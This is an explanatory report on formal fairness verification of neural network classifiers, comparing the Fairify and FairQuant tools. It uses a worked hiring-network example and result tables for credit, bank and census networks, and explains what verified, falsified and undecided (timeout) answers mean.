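# Verified, falsified and undecided results in neural network fairness verification, and what a timeout means

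## What does a fairness verifier check, and what are its three answers?

Neural network fairness verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether an attribute such as sex, race or age can ever change a trained neural network's decision. It is a branch of formal verification, which proves statements about how a program behaves on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. The networks are mostly small classifiers that take rows of personal data and predict, for example, whether a borrower is a good credit risk or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A bank or an employer may act on the prediction.

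A fairness verifier takes a trained network, the attribute that should not matter and a range of possible inputs. It returns a proof that the attribute never changes the decision in that range, an example of two people for whom it does, or an undecided result, often because time ran out.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a constraint solver, also called an SMT solver, which finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) instead uses bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Kim and colleagues ran both tools on the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan had collected, plus seven of their own, so the results can be compared directly.

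### The network and its decision

A feed-forward network does simple calculations in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, usually together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns any other sum into 0. A neuron is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer of a yes-or-no classifier produces a single number, the score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same decision.

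Many classifiers also convert the score y into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−y)). This function always increases with y and equals one half at y = 0, so the probability is above one half exactly when the score is above 0. Biswas and Rajan therefore drop the sigmoid and reason about the score directly.

Kim and colleagues explain their method on a hiring network small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs: an interview score x1 from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex x2 (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), and years of experience x3 from 0 to 5. Two hidden neurons feed the output:

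h1 = ReLU(2x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.2x3)

h2 = ReLU(−0.2x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.4x3)

score = 0.2h1 − h2

The decision is positive if the score is above 0 and negative otherwise. For a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, h1 is 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 and h2 is −0.2 + 1.2 = 1, so the score is 1.12 − 1 = 0.12 and the decision is positive. For a man with the same interview score and experience, h1 is 6.1 and h2 is 1.7, so the score is 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 and the decision is negative.

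### Individual fairness is a claim about all pairs

Sex is the protected attribute here, the input that should not affect the decision. Individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in the protected attribute always get the same decision. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write it as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

for all x, and for all s and s′: f(x, s) = f(x, s′)

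where x stands for the unprotected attributes, s and s′ for any two values of the protected one, and f for the network's decision. The words "for all" refer to an input domain, the set of all inputs that the verifier has to consider, given as a range for each attribute. Biswas and Rajan take the ranges from the training data; for a census data set, weekly working hours run from 1 to 100. The domain then contains every combination of values within those ranges, including people whom no data set has ever recorded.

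Individual fairness is a claim about all pairs that differ only in the protected attribute, so one pair that gets two different decisions is enough to refute it. Such a pair is called a counterexample pair. The man and woman above are one, so the hiring network is not individually fair on its domain, regardless of how it treats everyone else. A single pair with equal decisions doesn't prove the network fair, because other pairs might still get different decisions.

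The claim is also global, unlike robustness, the property that neural network verifiers most often check. Robustness means that small changes to one given input leave the decision unchanged, so a robustness verifier starts from a known person and searches nearby, while a fairness verifier has no given person to start from. Kim and colleagues point out that extending the robustness check to the whole domain would require the same decision for everyone, which would make the classifier useless.

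Some variants of individual fairness use a looser definition of who counts as similar. In Biswas and Rajan's variant, the two people may also differ slightly in unprotected attributes, for instance by five years of age. This makes the requirement stricter, since more pairs have to get the same prediction. Individual fairness here means the version where all unprotected attributes are equal, unless a variant is named.

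Group fairness requires that decision rates for whole groups, such as the share of women and the share of men who get a loan, differ by no more than a set amount. A network can meet this requirement and still fail individual fairness, because unequal decisions that favour some women can offset those that favour some men.

### Thirty pairs by hand

The hiring network has 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 possible applicants, which make 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same interview score and experience. The table gives the network's scores for each pair, computed in exact arithmetic, with the woman's score first and the counterexample pairs in bold.

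| Interview score | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40 / 0.00** | **0.44 / −0.16** | **0.28 / −0.32** | **0.12 / −0.48** | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.20 / −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.12 | **0.56 / −0.04** | **0.40 / −0.20** |
| 3 | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.48 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 0.72 | 1.16 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
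| 4 | 1.60 / 1.70 | 1.84 / 1.64 | 2.08 / 1.48 | 1.92 / 1.32 | 1.76 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 / 2.10 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 2.48 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.36 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.60 |

Twenty-four pairs are fair and six are not. In 22 of the fair pairs both applicants get a positive decision, and in the other two both get a negative one, which also counts as fair under this definition. In all six counterexample pairs, the woman gets a positive decision and the man a negative one. This happens because being a man adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the score through h1 and, wherever h2 is active for both applicants, subtracts 0.7 through h2. The net loss of 0.6 changes the decision only for applicants close enough to the threshold. Sex changes the score in 28 of the 30 pairs, but individual fairness concerns the decision.

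The result also depends on the domain. If the employer considered only applicants with an interview score of 3 or more, the domain would shrink to the bottom three rows, and the same network would be individually fair on those rows.

One of the six pairs is a counterexample only because the rule requires a score above 0 for a positive decision. With an interview score of 1 and no experience, the man scores exactly 0, so he gets a negative decision. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) counts a score of 0 as positive, which would make this pair fair. Biswas and Rajan's formula would not flag the pair either, because it requires one score strictly below 0 and the other strictly above it. Under both conventions, the network still has five counterexample pairs and remains unfair. If the domain contained only this pair, the choice of convention would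 reverse the result, so a fairness claim is incomplete unless it specifies how a score exactly at the threshold is classified.

### Why counting and sampling are not enough

Thirty pairs fit in a table, but the input domain of a real dataset can be far larger. The German credit data, a standard test case, describe 1,000 borrowers with 20 attributes each, and Kim and colleagues put the input domain at over 435 trillion possible individuals. Checking them all at a million evaluations a second would take almost fourteen years. A machine a thousand times as fast would need about five days, which is acceptable for one small network. However, each further attribute multiplies the count by the number of its possible values, and an attribute that can take any real value makes the domain infinite.

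Testing a random sample of pairs is a shortcut that works well for finding unfairness when it is common. Testing ten different pairs of the hiring network at random would miss all six counterexample pairs only about one time in fifteen. But if one pair in a million is unfair, 100,000 random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, even though a domain the size of the German credit one would contain hundreds of millions of unfair pairs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adapts a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to make the point that testing can show the presence of discrimination but not its absence.

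A smarter search is more likely to find a counterexample pair, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that the network is fair. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes a search that starts from selected people and works out which changes to the protected attribute would send the calculation down a new path through the network. If it gets through all the selected people without finding a counterexample, it returns "no witness found". That result applies only to those people, while a proof has to cover the rest of the domain too, without visiting each member.

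### The three answers

A verifier checks the claim that all pairs of similar people get equal decisions by searching for a pair that gets different ones. If an exhaustive search finds no such pair, the claim is proved. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also frames individual fairness verification as the question of whether two similar people with different outcomes exist. Biswas and Rajan give the solver a formula that describes such a pair: both people are in the input domain, they agree on every unprotected attribute, they differ in the protected one, and their scores fall on opposite sides of 0.

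The solver returns one of three results. SAT, for satisfiable, means that it found values that make the formula true. These values form a counterexample pair, so the network is falsified. UNSAT means that no such values exist, so the input domain contains no counterexample pair and the network is verified. UNKNOWN means that the solver established neither, so the network stays undecided. On the full hiring domain, a correct solver that finished would return SAT. Its counterexample could be any of the bold pairs except the one in which the man scores exactly 0, which this formula does not count as a violation. On the domain with interview scores from 3 to 5, it would return UNSAT.

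SAT is easy to misread as a pass, but it means that the property is violated, because the formula describes the violation. This convention is general in the field. In the annual competition for neural network verifiers, each specification defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In this report, a single counterexample pair is enough for a "falsified" result, whereas in FairQuant the word applies only to a set of inputs in which every pair gets different decisions.

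A network is either fair or unfair on its domain. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a standard language for writing queries to network verifiers, calls a query satisfiable if some input makes all its conditions true and unsatisfiable otherwise. The third answer, undecided, means that the tool did not establish which of the two holds. SMT-LIB (2026), the corresponding standard for constraint solvers, defines "unknown" as an inconclusive search and lists resource limits, incompleteness of the solver and "other reasons" as causes. A timeout, where the tool reaches its time limit, is therefore one of several reasons a result can be undecided.

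The third answer, undecided, is common. When Biswas and Rajan gave Fairify 30 minutes for each of their 25 networks, it falsified 19, left six undecided and verified none.

### Sound and complete

Users can rely more on a definite answer if the tool is sound, meaning that it never reports a false result. Most authors define the term for proofs only. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for example, calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true. This focus is practical, because anyone can check a counterexample pair by running both inputs through the network and comparing the decisions. When two tools disagree, the competition's organisers accept a reported violation only if its counterexample passes this check. A "verified" result has no such quick check, so users have to trust the tool. The competition therefore penalises wrong answers heavily. A correct answer earns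 10 points, a timeout, an error or an "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a tool that always answered "undecided" would be sound. The other property that matters is completeness. A complete verifier always reaches a definite result if it has enough time and memory, but that can be far more than anyone has. If a complete tool is stopped after 30 minutes, it may have needed one more minute or another hundred years.

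An incomplete tool can also finish early without determining whether the property holds. *FAME* (2026) describes how this happens with bound propagation. The calculated limits on the output always contain the true values, but they may be too wide to prove a property that does hold, leaving the tool in a "don't know" state. Zhang and Sun describe a sound verifier's approval as a sufficient but not necessary condition for fairness, meaning that a fair network can fail to get approval.

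## How does a constraint solver reach a verdict?

Fairify describes a counterexample pair in a formula and passes that formula to Z3, a freely available constraint solver. Z3 rarely finishes on the full formula. Biswas and Rajan gave it 30 hours per network, and it settled one of the 25. Fairify therefore divides the input domain into regions and shrinks the network separately for each region before calling the solver. This helps because many neurons are always inactive within a small part of the domain and have no effect on the decision there, as *Verifying Neural Networks for Individual Fairness*, Biswas's short account of the tool, explains.

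### The formula

For a network M, the solver looks for two people, x and x′, who meet all of these conditions at once:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| lbᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ ubᵢ and lbᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ ubᵢ, for every attribute i | Both people lie in the input domain, between the lower and upper bound of each attribute |
| xⱼ = x′ⱼ, for every unprotected attribute j | They agree on everything that may affect the decision |
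| xₖ ≠ x′ₖ, for every protected attribute k | They differ in the protected attribute |
| y = M(x) and y′ = M(x′) | y and y′ are the network's scores for the two people |
| (y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0) | The scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold |

Written out in full, the line y = M(x), y′ = M(x′) makes up most of the formula. It includes every weighted sum and every ReLU in the network twice, because neither person is known in advance and the solver has to work out both scores. Huang and colleagues combine the two copies into one larger network. Its inputs are the first person's protected attribute, the shared unprotected attributes and the second person's protected attribute, and it outputs 1 when the two decisions differ. They prove that the original network has a counterexample pair exactly when some valid input makes the larger network output 1.

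Biswas and Rajan define a counterexample pair as two people who differ in at least one protected attribute, but their printed formula requires a difference in all of them. If race and sex were both protected, the formula would miss a pair that differs only in sex. Huang and colleagues require at least one difference. The discrepancy does not affect Biswas and Rajan's main results because each run protects a single attribute.

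Small changes to the formula allow it to test other fairness properties. It can allow unprotected attributes to differ by up to a set maximum instead of requiring them to be equal, so that the two people need only be similar. Narrowing the bounds tests what Biswas and Rajan call targeted fairness, for example whether a network is fair to people in sales who have at least a high-school education and work more than 50 hours a week.

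### How the solver searches

The ReLU functions make the formula hard to solve because the solver has to account for two cases for each neuron, active and inactive. Once it has fixed a case for every neuron, each score is a weighted sum of the attributes, and checking whether such sums can meet the conditions is much easier. The solver can return SAT as soon as it finds a solution for one combination of cases, but it has to rule out every combination to return UNSAT.

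The hiring network is small enough to follow this by hand. Its first hidden neuron, h1, is active for every applicant, so only h2 needs two cases. Where h2 is active, the score simplifies to 0.6x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.16x3, and where it is inactive, the score is 0.2h1, which is always positive. For interview scores from 3 to 5, the combinations are:

| h2 for the woman | h2 for the man | Can the decisions differ? |
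|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | No, both scores are positive |
| Active | Active | No, her score is at least 1.0 and his at least 0.4 |
| Inactive | Active | No, her score is positive and his is at least 0.4 |
| Active | Inactive | Impossible, because his sum in h2 is always 0.7 higher than hers |

No combination allows a counterexample pair, so the solver returns UNSAT without checking the 18 pairs one by one. On the full domain, the case where h2 is active for both inputs has a solution, such as the pair with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, so the solver returns SAT.

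One uncertain neuron, present in both copies of the network, produced four combinations. Each additional uncertain neuron can multiply that number again, which is why much of Fairify's method is devoted to removing neurons before the solver starts.

### Splitting the domain into regions

The user sets a maximum width for an attribute's range. Fairify cuts every wider range into pieces of about that width, and each combination of pieces is one region. One of Biswas and Rajan's three datasets, Bank Marketing, covers 45,000 clients of a Portuguese bank, and the networks predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. With a maximum width of 100, Fairify divided the Bank Marketing domain into 510 regions and the German credit domain into 201. For Adult Census, the income dataset, Biswas and Rajan set the width to 10 and got 16,000 regions.

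Each region has its own copy of the network and its own formula with narrower bounds. A counterexample pair in one region is also one for the whole domain, so a single SAT result falsifies the network. An UNSAT result covers only its own region, so Fairify can verify the network only if every region returns UNSAT. If no region returns SAT but at least one is unsettled or untried, the network is undecided.

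Suppose Fairify split the hiring domain between interview scores 2 and 3. The solver would return SAT for the lower region and UNSAT for the upper one, so the network would be falsified. If the solver instead ran out of time on the lower region, the result for the whole domain would be undecided, even though the proof for the upper region covers 18 of the 30 pairs.

All this depends on both members of a pair falling into the same region, so the protected attribute's range has to stay whole. Biswas and Rajan's printed algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because it splits any range wider than a set maximum unless the query allows the two people to differ slightly in that attribute. If age in years were protected and the maximum width were 10, no single region would contain a pair aged 35 and 65, and the solver would never check that pair. Their main results avoid the problem because race and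 sex have at most five values in these data and, as Kim and colleagues note, Fairify's bank data reduce age to two values.

### Removing neurons without changing any decision

For each region, Fairify calculates the largest and smallest values each neuron's sum can take. For the largest, it uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. For the smallest, it does the opposite. If the largest sum is 0 or less, the neuron is inactive for everyone in the region, and Fairify deletes it. If the smallest sum is above 0, the ReLU never changes the sum, so Fairify keeps the neuron but drops the ReLU, which leaves the solver one case instead of two.

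For hiring applicants with an interview score of 4 or 5 and no experience, the sum in h2 is at most −0.2 × 4 + 0.7 = −0.1, so h2 is always 0 and can be removed. The remaining score is 0.2h1, which is at least 1.6 in this region, so no decision can differ. For applicants with an interview score of 1 or 2 and at least three years of experience, the sum in h2 is at least −0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.8. h2 must be kept in this region, but its ReLU can be removed because it leaves a positive sum unchanged.

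Biswas and Rajan call this sound pruning. Inside its region, the smaller network makes the same decisions as the original, so a proof or counterexample for one holds for the other.

The limits get looser in deeper layers, so the test misses many neurons that are always inactive. Fairify therefore uses the solver to check each remaining neuron separately, using only the limits of the previous layer. Biswas and Rajan report that this second check finds more inactive neurons. Their description doesn't make clear how, since the interval calculation already gives the exact maximum of a single weighted sum over a given set of ranges.

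Pruning removes a much larger share of neurons from some networks than from others. On average, it removed 96 per cent of the neurons in BM3, a bank network, and 11 per cent in AC11, a census network.

### A counterexample from the census data

Biswas and Rajan show one region in full, from a census network called AC3. Sound pruning removed 86.27 per cent of the network there. This matches 44 of 51 neurons (50 hidden and one output), which would leave six hidden neurons in each copy. The two copies together would then have at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of cases, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ before pruning. Z3 returned SAT after 21.47 seconds with the following pair, in which many of the values are numeric codes for categories.

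| Attribute | Range in the region | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80–89 | 89 | 89 |
| Work class | 0–6 | 6 | 6 |
| Education | 0–9 | 9 | 9 |
| Education level (number) | 11–16 | 14 | 14 |
| Marital status | 0–6 | 1 | 1 |
| Occupation | 0–9 | 0 | 0 |
| Relationship | 0–5 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0–4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sex** | 0–1 | **1** | **0** |
| Capital gain | 10–19 | 14 | 14 |
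| Capital loss | 0–9 | 8 | 8 |
| Hours per week | 51–60 | 59 | 59 |
| Native country | 30–39 | 39 | 39 |

The paper presents this as a query about race, but it prints the values without labels. The table follows the dataset's usual column order, in which the value that differs is sex. A query about race would have required both people to have the same sex, so the pair probably comes from another run, unless the paper uses a different column order. The paper also says that the network put the two people in the "bad" and "good" credit classes, although AC3 predicts income. If the usual order applies, the pair is evidence that AC3 discriminates by sex.

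### Time limits and the second attempt

Fairify shuffles the regions and checks them one at a time, so that a run that stops early has sampled different parts of the domain. In the main experiment, the solver had 100 seconds per region and each network had 30 minutes in total. Fairify continued after the first SAT result because a developer can use the results for other regions to see where the network is unfair.

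When the solver reaches the 100-second limit, Fairify prunes the network further by removing neurons that merely seem inactive, then tries again for up to another 100 seconds. To find these neurons, it runs the network on 1,000 random valid inputs and lists the neurons that were never active. It deletes a listed neuron only if the size of its value falls below the 5th percentile for the other neurons in the same layer.

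This second kind of pruning, which Biswas and Rajan call heuristic, removes neurons without proving that they are always inactive. A neuron that is active for one input in 10,000 would stay inactive through 1,000 random inputs about nine times in ten. The comparison of sizes makes a wrong deletion less likely but can't rule it out. Any result from the second attempt therefore holds for the pruned network but may not hold for the original. Users can still check a SAT result on the original network, but not an UNSAT result.

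Biswas and Rajan's solution is to deploy the pruned network in place of the original. Each region has its own pruned copy, so the deployed system would look up an applicant's region and use that region's copy. The fairness proof would still hold, provided that the protected attribute's range isn't split between regions, because both members of a pair would then go to the same copy. They measured no loss of accuracy from heuristic pruning, which is a good reason to think the pruned copies are usable. It doesn't make the proof valid for the original network, though, because two networks can be equally accurate on test data and still decide differently on rare inputs.

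The second attempt rarely changed the outcome. According to Biswas and Rajan, Fairify needed it in 13.98 per cent of cases and got a result in 19.38 per cent of those, or under 3 per cent of all cases. In their main table, however, Fairify made a second attempt in 182 of 3,020 regions (6 per cent) and got a result in 48 of those (26 per cent). The percentages they report may include runs with other protected attributes, which the table omits.

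A region that times out on both attempts takes at least 200 seconds, so about nine such regions use up the 30-minute total. This happened on AC11, where Fairify tried nine of the 16,000 regions and settled none.

### Results for the 25 networks

The networks are small, with 9 to 300 hidden neurons by Kim and colleagues' count. Sixteen come from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work, and the rest come from earlier research. The protected attribute was age for the bank networks (BM), sex for the German credit networks (GC) and race for the census networks (AC). "Settled" below means the share of all regions for which the solver returned SAT or UNSAT.

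| Network | Regions tried | SAT | UNSAT | Undecided | Settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM1 | 75 of 510 | 9 | 58 | 8 | 13.14% | Falsified |
| BM2 | 141 of 510 | 30 | 103 | 8 | 26.08% | Falsified |
| BM3 | 139 of 510 | 27 | 108 | 4 | 26.47% | Falsified |
| BM4 | 37 of 510 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 6.08% | Falsified |
| BM5 | 510 of 510 | 114 | 394 | 2 | 99.61% | Falsified |
| BM6 | 510 of 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 100% | Falsified |
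| BM7 | 124 of 510 | 62 | 57 | 5 | 23.33% | Falsified |
| BM8 | 23 of 510 | 0 | 16 | 7 | 3.14% | Undecided |
| GC1 | 31 of 201 | 27 | 0 | 4 | 13.43% | Falsified |
| GC2 | 11 of 201 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1.99% | Falsified |
| GC3 | 201 of 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 100% | Falsified |
| GC4 | 201 of 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 100% | Falsified |
| GC5 | 12 of 201 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1.49% | Undecided |
| AC1 | 29 of 16,000 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 0.14% | Falsified |
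| AC2 | 15 of 16,000 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.04% | Falsified |
| AC3 | 23 of 16,000 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0.11% | Falsified |
| AC4 | 8 of 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% | Undecided |
| AC5 | 10 of 16,000 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.02% | Falsified |
| AC6 | 19 of 16,000 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 0.07% | Falsified |
| AC7 | 14 of 16,000 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.04% | Undecided |
| AC8 | 101 of 16,000 | 82 | 19 | 0 | 0.63% | Falsified |
| AC9 | 741 of 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 4.63% | Falsified |
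| AC10 | 20 of 16,000 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.09% | Falsified |
| AC11 | 9 of 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0% | Undecided |
| AC12 | 16 of 16,000 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0.04% | Undecided |

Fairify returned SAT for 19 of the 25 models within 30 minutes, meaning it found a violation in each. Biswas and Rajan write that these 19 "were verified", by which they mean that the tool reached a definite answer, but readers can easily take this to mean that most of the networks passed. Huang and colleagues, who tested the same networks, correctly list the 19 as ones where Fairify found a violation. In a later run with doubled limits, Fairify falsified three of the six undecided networks.

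The 19 falsifications don't depend on heuristic pruning. Every falsified network has more SAT regions than regions settled on the second attempt, so at least one counterexample came from a network that produces exactly the same decisions as the original.

A network can be falsified after the verifier has examined almost none of its domain. For AC1, Fairify settled 23 of 16,000 regions (0.14 per cent), and eight of those contained a counterexample pair. The run doesn't show whether AC1 is fair in the 15,971 regions that Fairify never tried.

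No network was verified, partly because of the set-up. To check 16,000 regions in 30 minutes, Fairify would have had to settle about nine per second. On AC9, its fastest census network, it took 2.44 seconds per region, so the whole domain would have taken almost eleven hours. None of the 12 census networks could therefore have been verified in the time allowed, even if it was fair. Fairify reached every region of only four networks (BM5, BM6, GC3 and GC4), and all four contained counterexample pairs. Larger regions would have reduced the number to check, but their wider ranges would have allowed less pruning.

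Biswas and Rajan also ran four other queries on each network. Two allowed small differences in an unprotected attribute, and two targeted a specific population. Fairify found a counterexample in 86 of these 100 runs, left 14 undecided and verified none.

GC4 came closest to verification. Fairify checked all 201 of GC4's regions in a little over three minutes; 199 returned UNSAT and two returned SAT. One of the 201 answers came from the second attempt, so even if the two SAT regions had been fair, part of the proof might have applied only to a pruned copy of the network. The violations in GC4 are hard to find by testing. Using the same protected attribute, Huang and colleagues searched from 1,500 people in the data and found no counterexample pair.

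For networks that Fairify can't finish, the result can depend on the random order in which it checks the regions. Biswas and Rajan's run left BM8 undecided. Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on BM8 again, with the same protected attribute and time limits but on a computer with an eighth of the memory, and found a counterexample pair.

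## How does bound propagation reach a verdict?

A constraint solver slows down because each uncertain neuron can multiply the number of cases it must rule out. FairQuant avoids going through these cases by calculating a lower and an upper limit on the network's score for all the women in a region at once, then doing the same for all the men. Each group's limits take one pass through the network, however many neurons are uncertain. FairQuant then checks on which side of the threshold the limits fall. If this doesn't settle the region, it halves the region and tries again on each half. The limits may be too wide to settle a region even when every pair in it is fair.

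### Comparing the limits with the threshold

FairQuant starts with the whole input domain as a single region. It makes two copies of the region, one for each value of the protected attribute, and calculates limits on the score for each copy. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways for a region to be fair and two ways for it to be unfair:

| Limits for women | Limits for men | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
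| Both above 0 | Both above 0 | Fair | 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 |
| Both below 0 | Both below 0 | Fair | −2 to −1 and −3 to −2 |
| Both above 0 | Both below 0 | Unfair | 3 to 4 and −2 to −1 |
| Both below 0 | Both above 0 | Unfair | −2 to −1 and 3 to 4 |
| Any other combination | | Undecided | −1 to 2 for either group |

The first four results are proofs as long as the limits contain every true score. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that limits of this kind do. The paper introduced ReluVal, an earlier verifier whose method FairQuant builds on.

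FairQuant counts a region as unfair only if every pair in it gets different decisions, which is its stricter meaning of "falsified". It counts a region as fair only if everyone in it, man or woman, gets the same decision, whereas individual fairness requires only that the two people in each pair get the same decision. In the hiring network, the pair with an interview score of 5 and five years of experience gets two positive decisions, and the pair with an interview score of 1 and five years gets two negative ones, so both pairs are fair. FairQuant can't certify a region that contains both pairs, even with perfect limits, because the network's scores in that region lie on both sides of 0, so it has to separate the pairs first.

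This happens because FairQuant calculates the limits for women and men separately, which discards the information about who is paired with whom. Merging two copies of the network into one, as Huang and colleagues did, keeps the pairs together. Kim and colleagues tried this with α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier that also uses bound propagation. It found counterexample pairs within seconds, but it stopped at the first one and did not show how much of the domain was fair.

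If the protected attribute has three values, FairQuant calculates three sets of bounds. The region is fair if all three lie on the same side of the threshold.

### How the limits get loose

The simplest way to calculate limits is to work out the range of each neuron and combine the ranges. In the hiring network, h1 lies between 2 and 16 for women, and h2 lies between 0 and 1.8. The score is 0.2h1 − h2, so it must lie between 0.2 × 2 − 1.8 = −1.4 and 0.2 × 16 − 0 = 3.2.

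These limits are correct but much too wide. The lower limit combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, but no applicant has both, because the smallest h1 belongs to a woman with no experience and the largest h2 to a woman with five years. The true scores for women run from −0.20 to 2.52.

Keeping each neuron as a formula in the original attributes reduces this error, because terms that depend on the same attribute can then cancel out. The ReluVal paper gives the example of a small network that outputs a steering angle, which must not exceed 20. Combining ranges gives limits of 0 and 22, which leaves open whether the angle can exceed 20. Using formulas narrows the limits to 6 and 16, which proves that the angle is safe.

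Linear formulas are exact for weighted sums, but not always for ReLU. An uncertain neuron, which is active for some people in the region and inactive for others, has no single linear formula, so ReluVal replaces it with a numeric range from 0 to its largest possible value. For women in the hiring network, this gives the same limits as before, −1.4 and 3.2.

FairQuant's worked example uses a tighter method from Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Suppose the neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Two parallel straight lines then enclose ReLU(z):

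lower line: u/(u − l) × z

upper line: u/(u − l) × (z − l)

The lines are −l × u/(u − l) apart, which is the largest error this step can introduce. ReluVal's plain numbers can be wrong by as much as u. Wang and colleagues report that the lines removed 59.64 per cent more of the overestimation, on average, than ReluVal's method did.

For women, the sum in h2 is −0.2x1 + 0.4x3, which lies between −1 and 1.8. The slope is therefore 1.8/2.8 = 0.643, and the two lines are 0.643 apart. Multiplying out gives:

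−0.129x1 + 0.257x3 ≤ h2 ≤ −0.129x1 + 0.257x3 + 0.643

The score subtracts h2 from 0.2h1 = 0.4x1 + 0.24x3, so the upper limit on h2 gives the lower limit on the score, and vice versa:

0.529x1 − 0.017x3 − 0.643 ≤ score ≤ 0.529x1 − 0.017x3

The left side is smallest for an interview score of 1 and five years of experience, where it equals −0.2. The right side is largest for an interview score of 5 and no experience, where it equals 2.64. The same calculation for men gives limits of −0.8 and 2.368.

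Both intervals contain 0, so the whole domain is undecided. Exact intervals would contain 0 too, because some men and some women in the domain get positive decisions and others get negative ones. Men's true scores run from −0.80 to 2.24, so both lower limits are exact and both upper limits are only slightly too high.

Looseness matters more in larger networks because an error in one layer feeds into every later layer. But looseness comes only from uncertain neurons. If every neuron is always active or always inactive, the score is a single linear formula and its limits are exact.

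### Choosing where to split

Splitting a region therefore separates people who get positive decisions from people who get negative ones, and leaves fewer neurons uncertain in each part. ReluVal's developers prove that the overestimation shrinks towards zero as the parts get smaller. If every attribute's range is cut into N equal parts, the overestimation is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the original width and L measures how fast the output can change with the input.

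FairQuant halves the range of one attribute at a time, choosing the attribute with the most influence on the score. It estimates this influence by multiplying the attribute's gradient by the width of its range. The gradient is the change in the score when the attribute rises by one unit.

In the hiring network, raising the interview score by 1 adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the score through h1. If h2 is active, it adds another 0.2, because the interview score has a negative weight in h2 and h2 counts against the applicant. The gradient is therefore between 0.4 and 0.6. FairQuant takes the larger value and multiplies it by the width of the range:

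| Attribute | Gradient | Width of range | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview score | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Sex | −0.6 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Years of experience | −0.16 to 0.24 | 5 | 1.2 |

FairQuant splits the interview score. It never splits the protected attribute, sex, because each copy of the region contains only one sex, which gives that attribute a width of 0. This avoids the flaw in Fairify's printed algorithm, which can put the two members of a pair in different regions. Since women and men can have different gradients, FairQuant averages the two before multiplying by the width. A poor choice of attribute wastes time but can't produce a false result, because the proof doesn't use the gradients.

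Other verifiers split neurons instead of inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that an input split usually halves the range of one attribute, while a neuron split fixes one neuron as active or inactive, which removes the looseness that neuron causes. Wang and colleagues chose neuron splits because halving inputs becomes much less efficient as the number of attributes grows. Input splits suit FairQuant because every region stays a simple set of ranges, so its share of the domain is easy to calculate. A neuron split cuts the domain along a slanted line, such as 0.4x3 = 0.2x1, which makes the size of each piece harder to calculate.

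### The hiring network, region by region

The first split separates interview scores of 1 to 3 from scores of 4 and 5. FairQuant certifies the upper part, splits the lower part again, and certifies the applicants with a score of 3.

| Interview score | Limits for women | Limits for men | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −0.20 to 2.64 | −0.80 to 2.37 | Undecided | 30 |
| 4–5 | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.00 to 2.36 | Fair | 12 (40%) |
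| 1–3 | −0.20 to 1.65 | −0.80 to 1.20 | Undecided | 18 |
| 3 | 1.00 to 1.62 | 0.40 to 1.20 | Fair | 6 (20%) |
| 1–2 | −0.20 to 1.13 | −0.80 to 0.60 | Undecided | 12 |

Kim and colleagues end their example here, with 60 per cent of the domain certified. The table of all 30 pairs shows that 80 per cent are fair and 20 per cent unfair, so six fair pairs and all six unfair ones are still among the 12 undecided pairs. Splitting by years of experience as well settles almost all of them:

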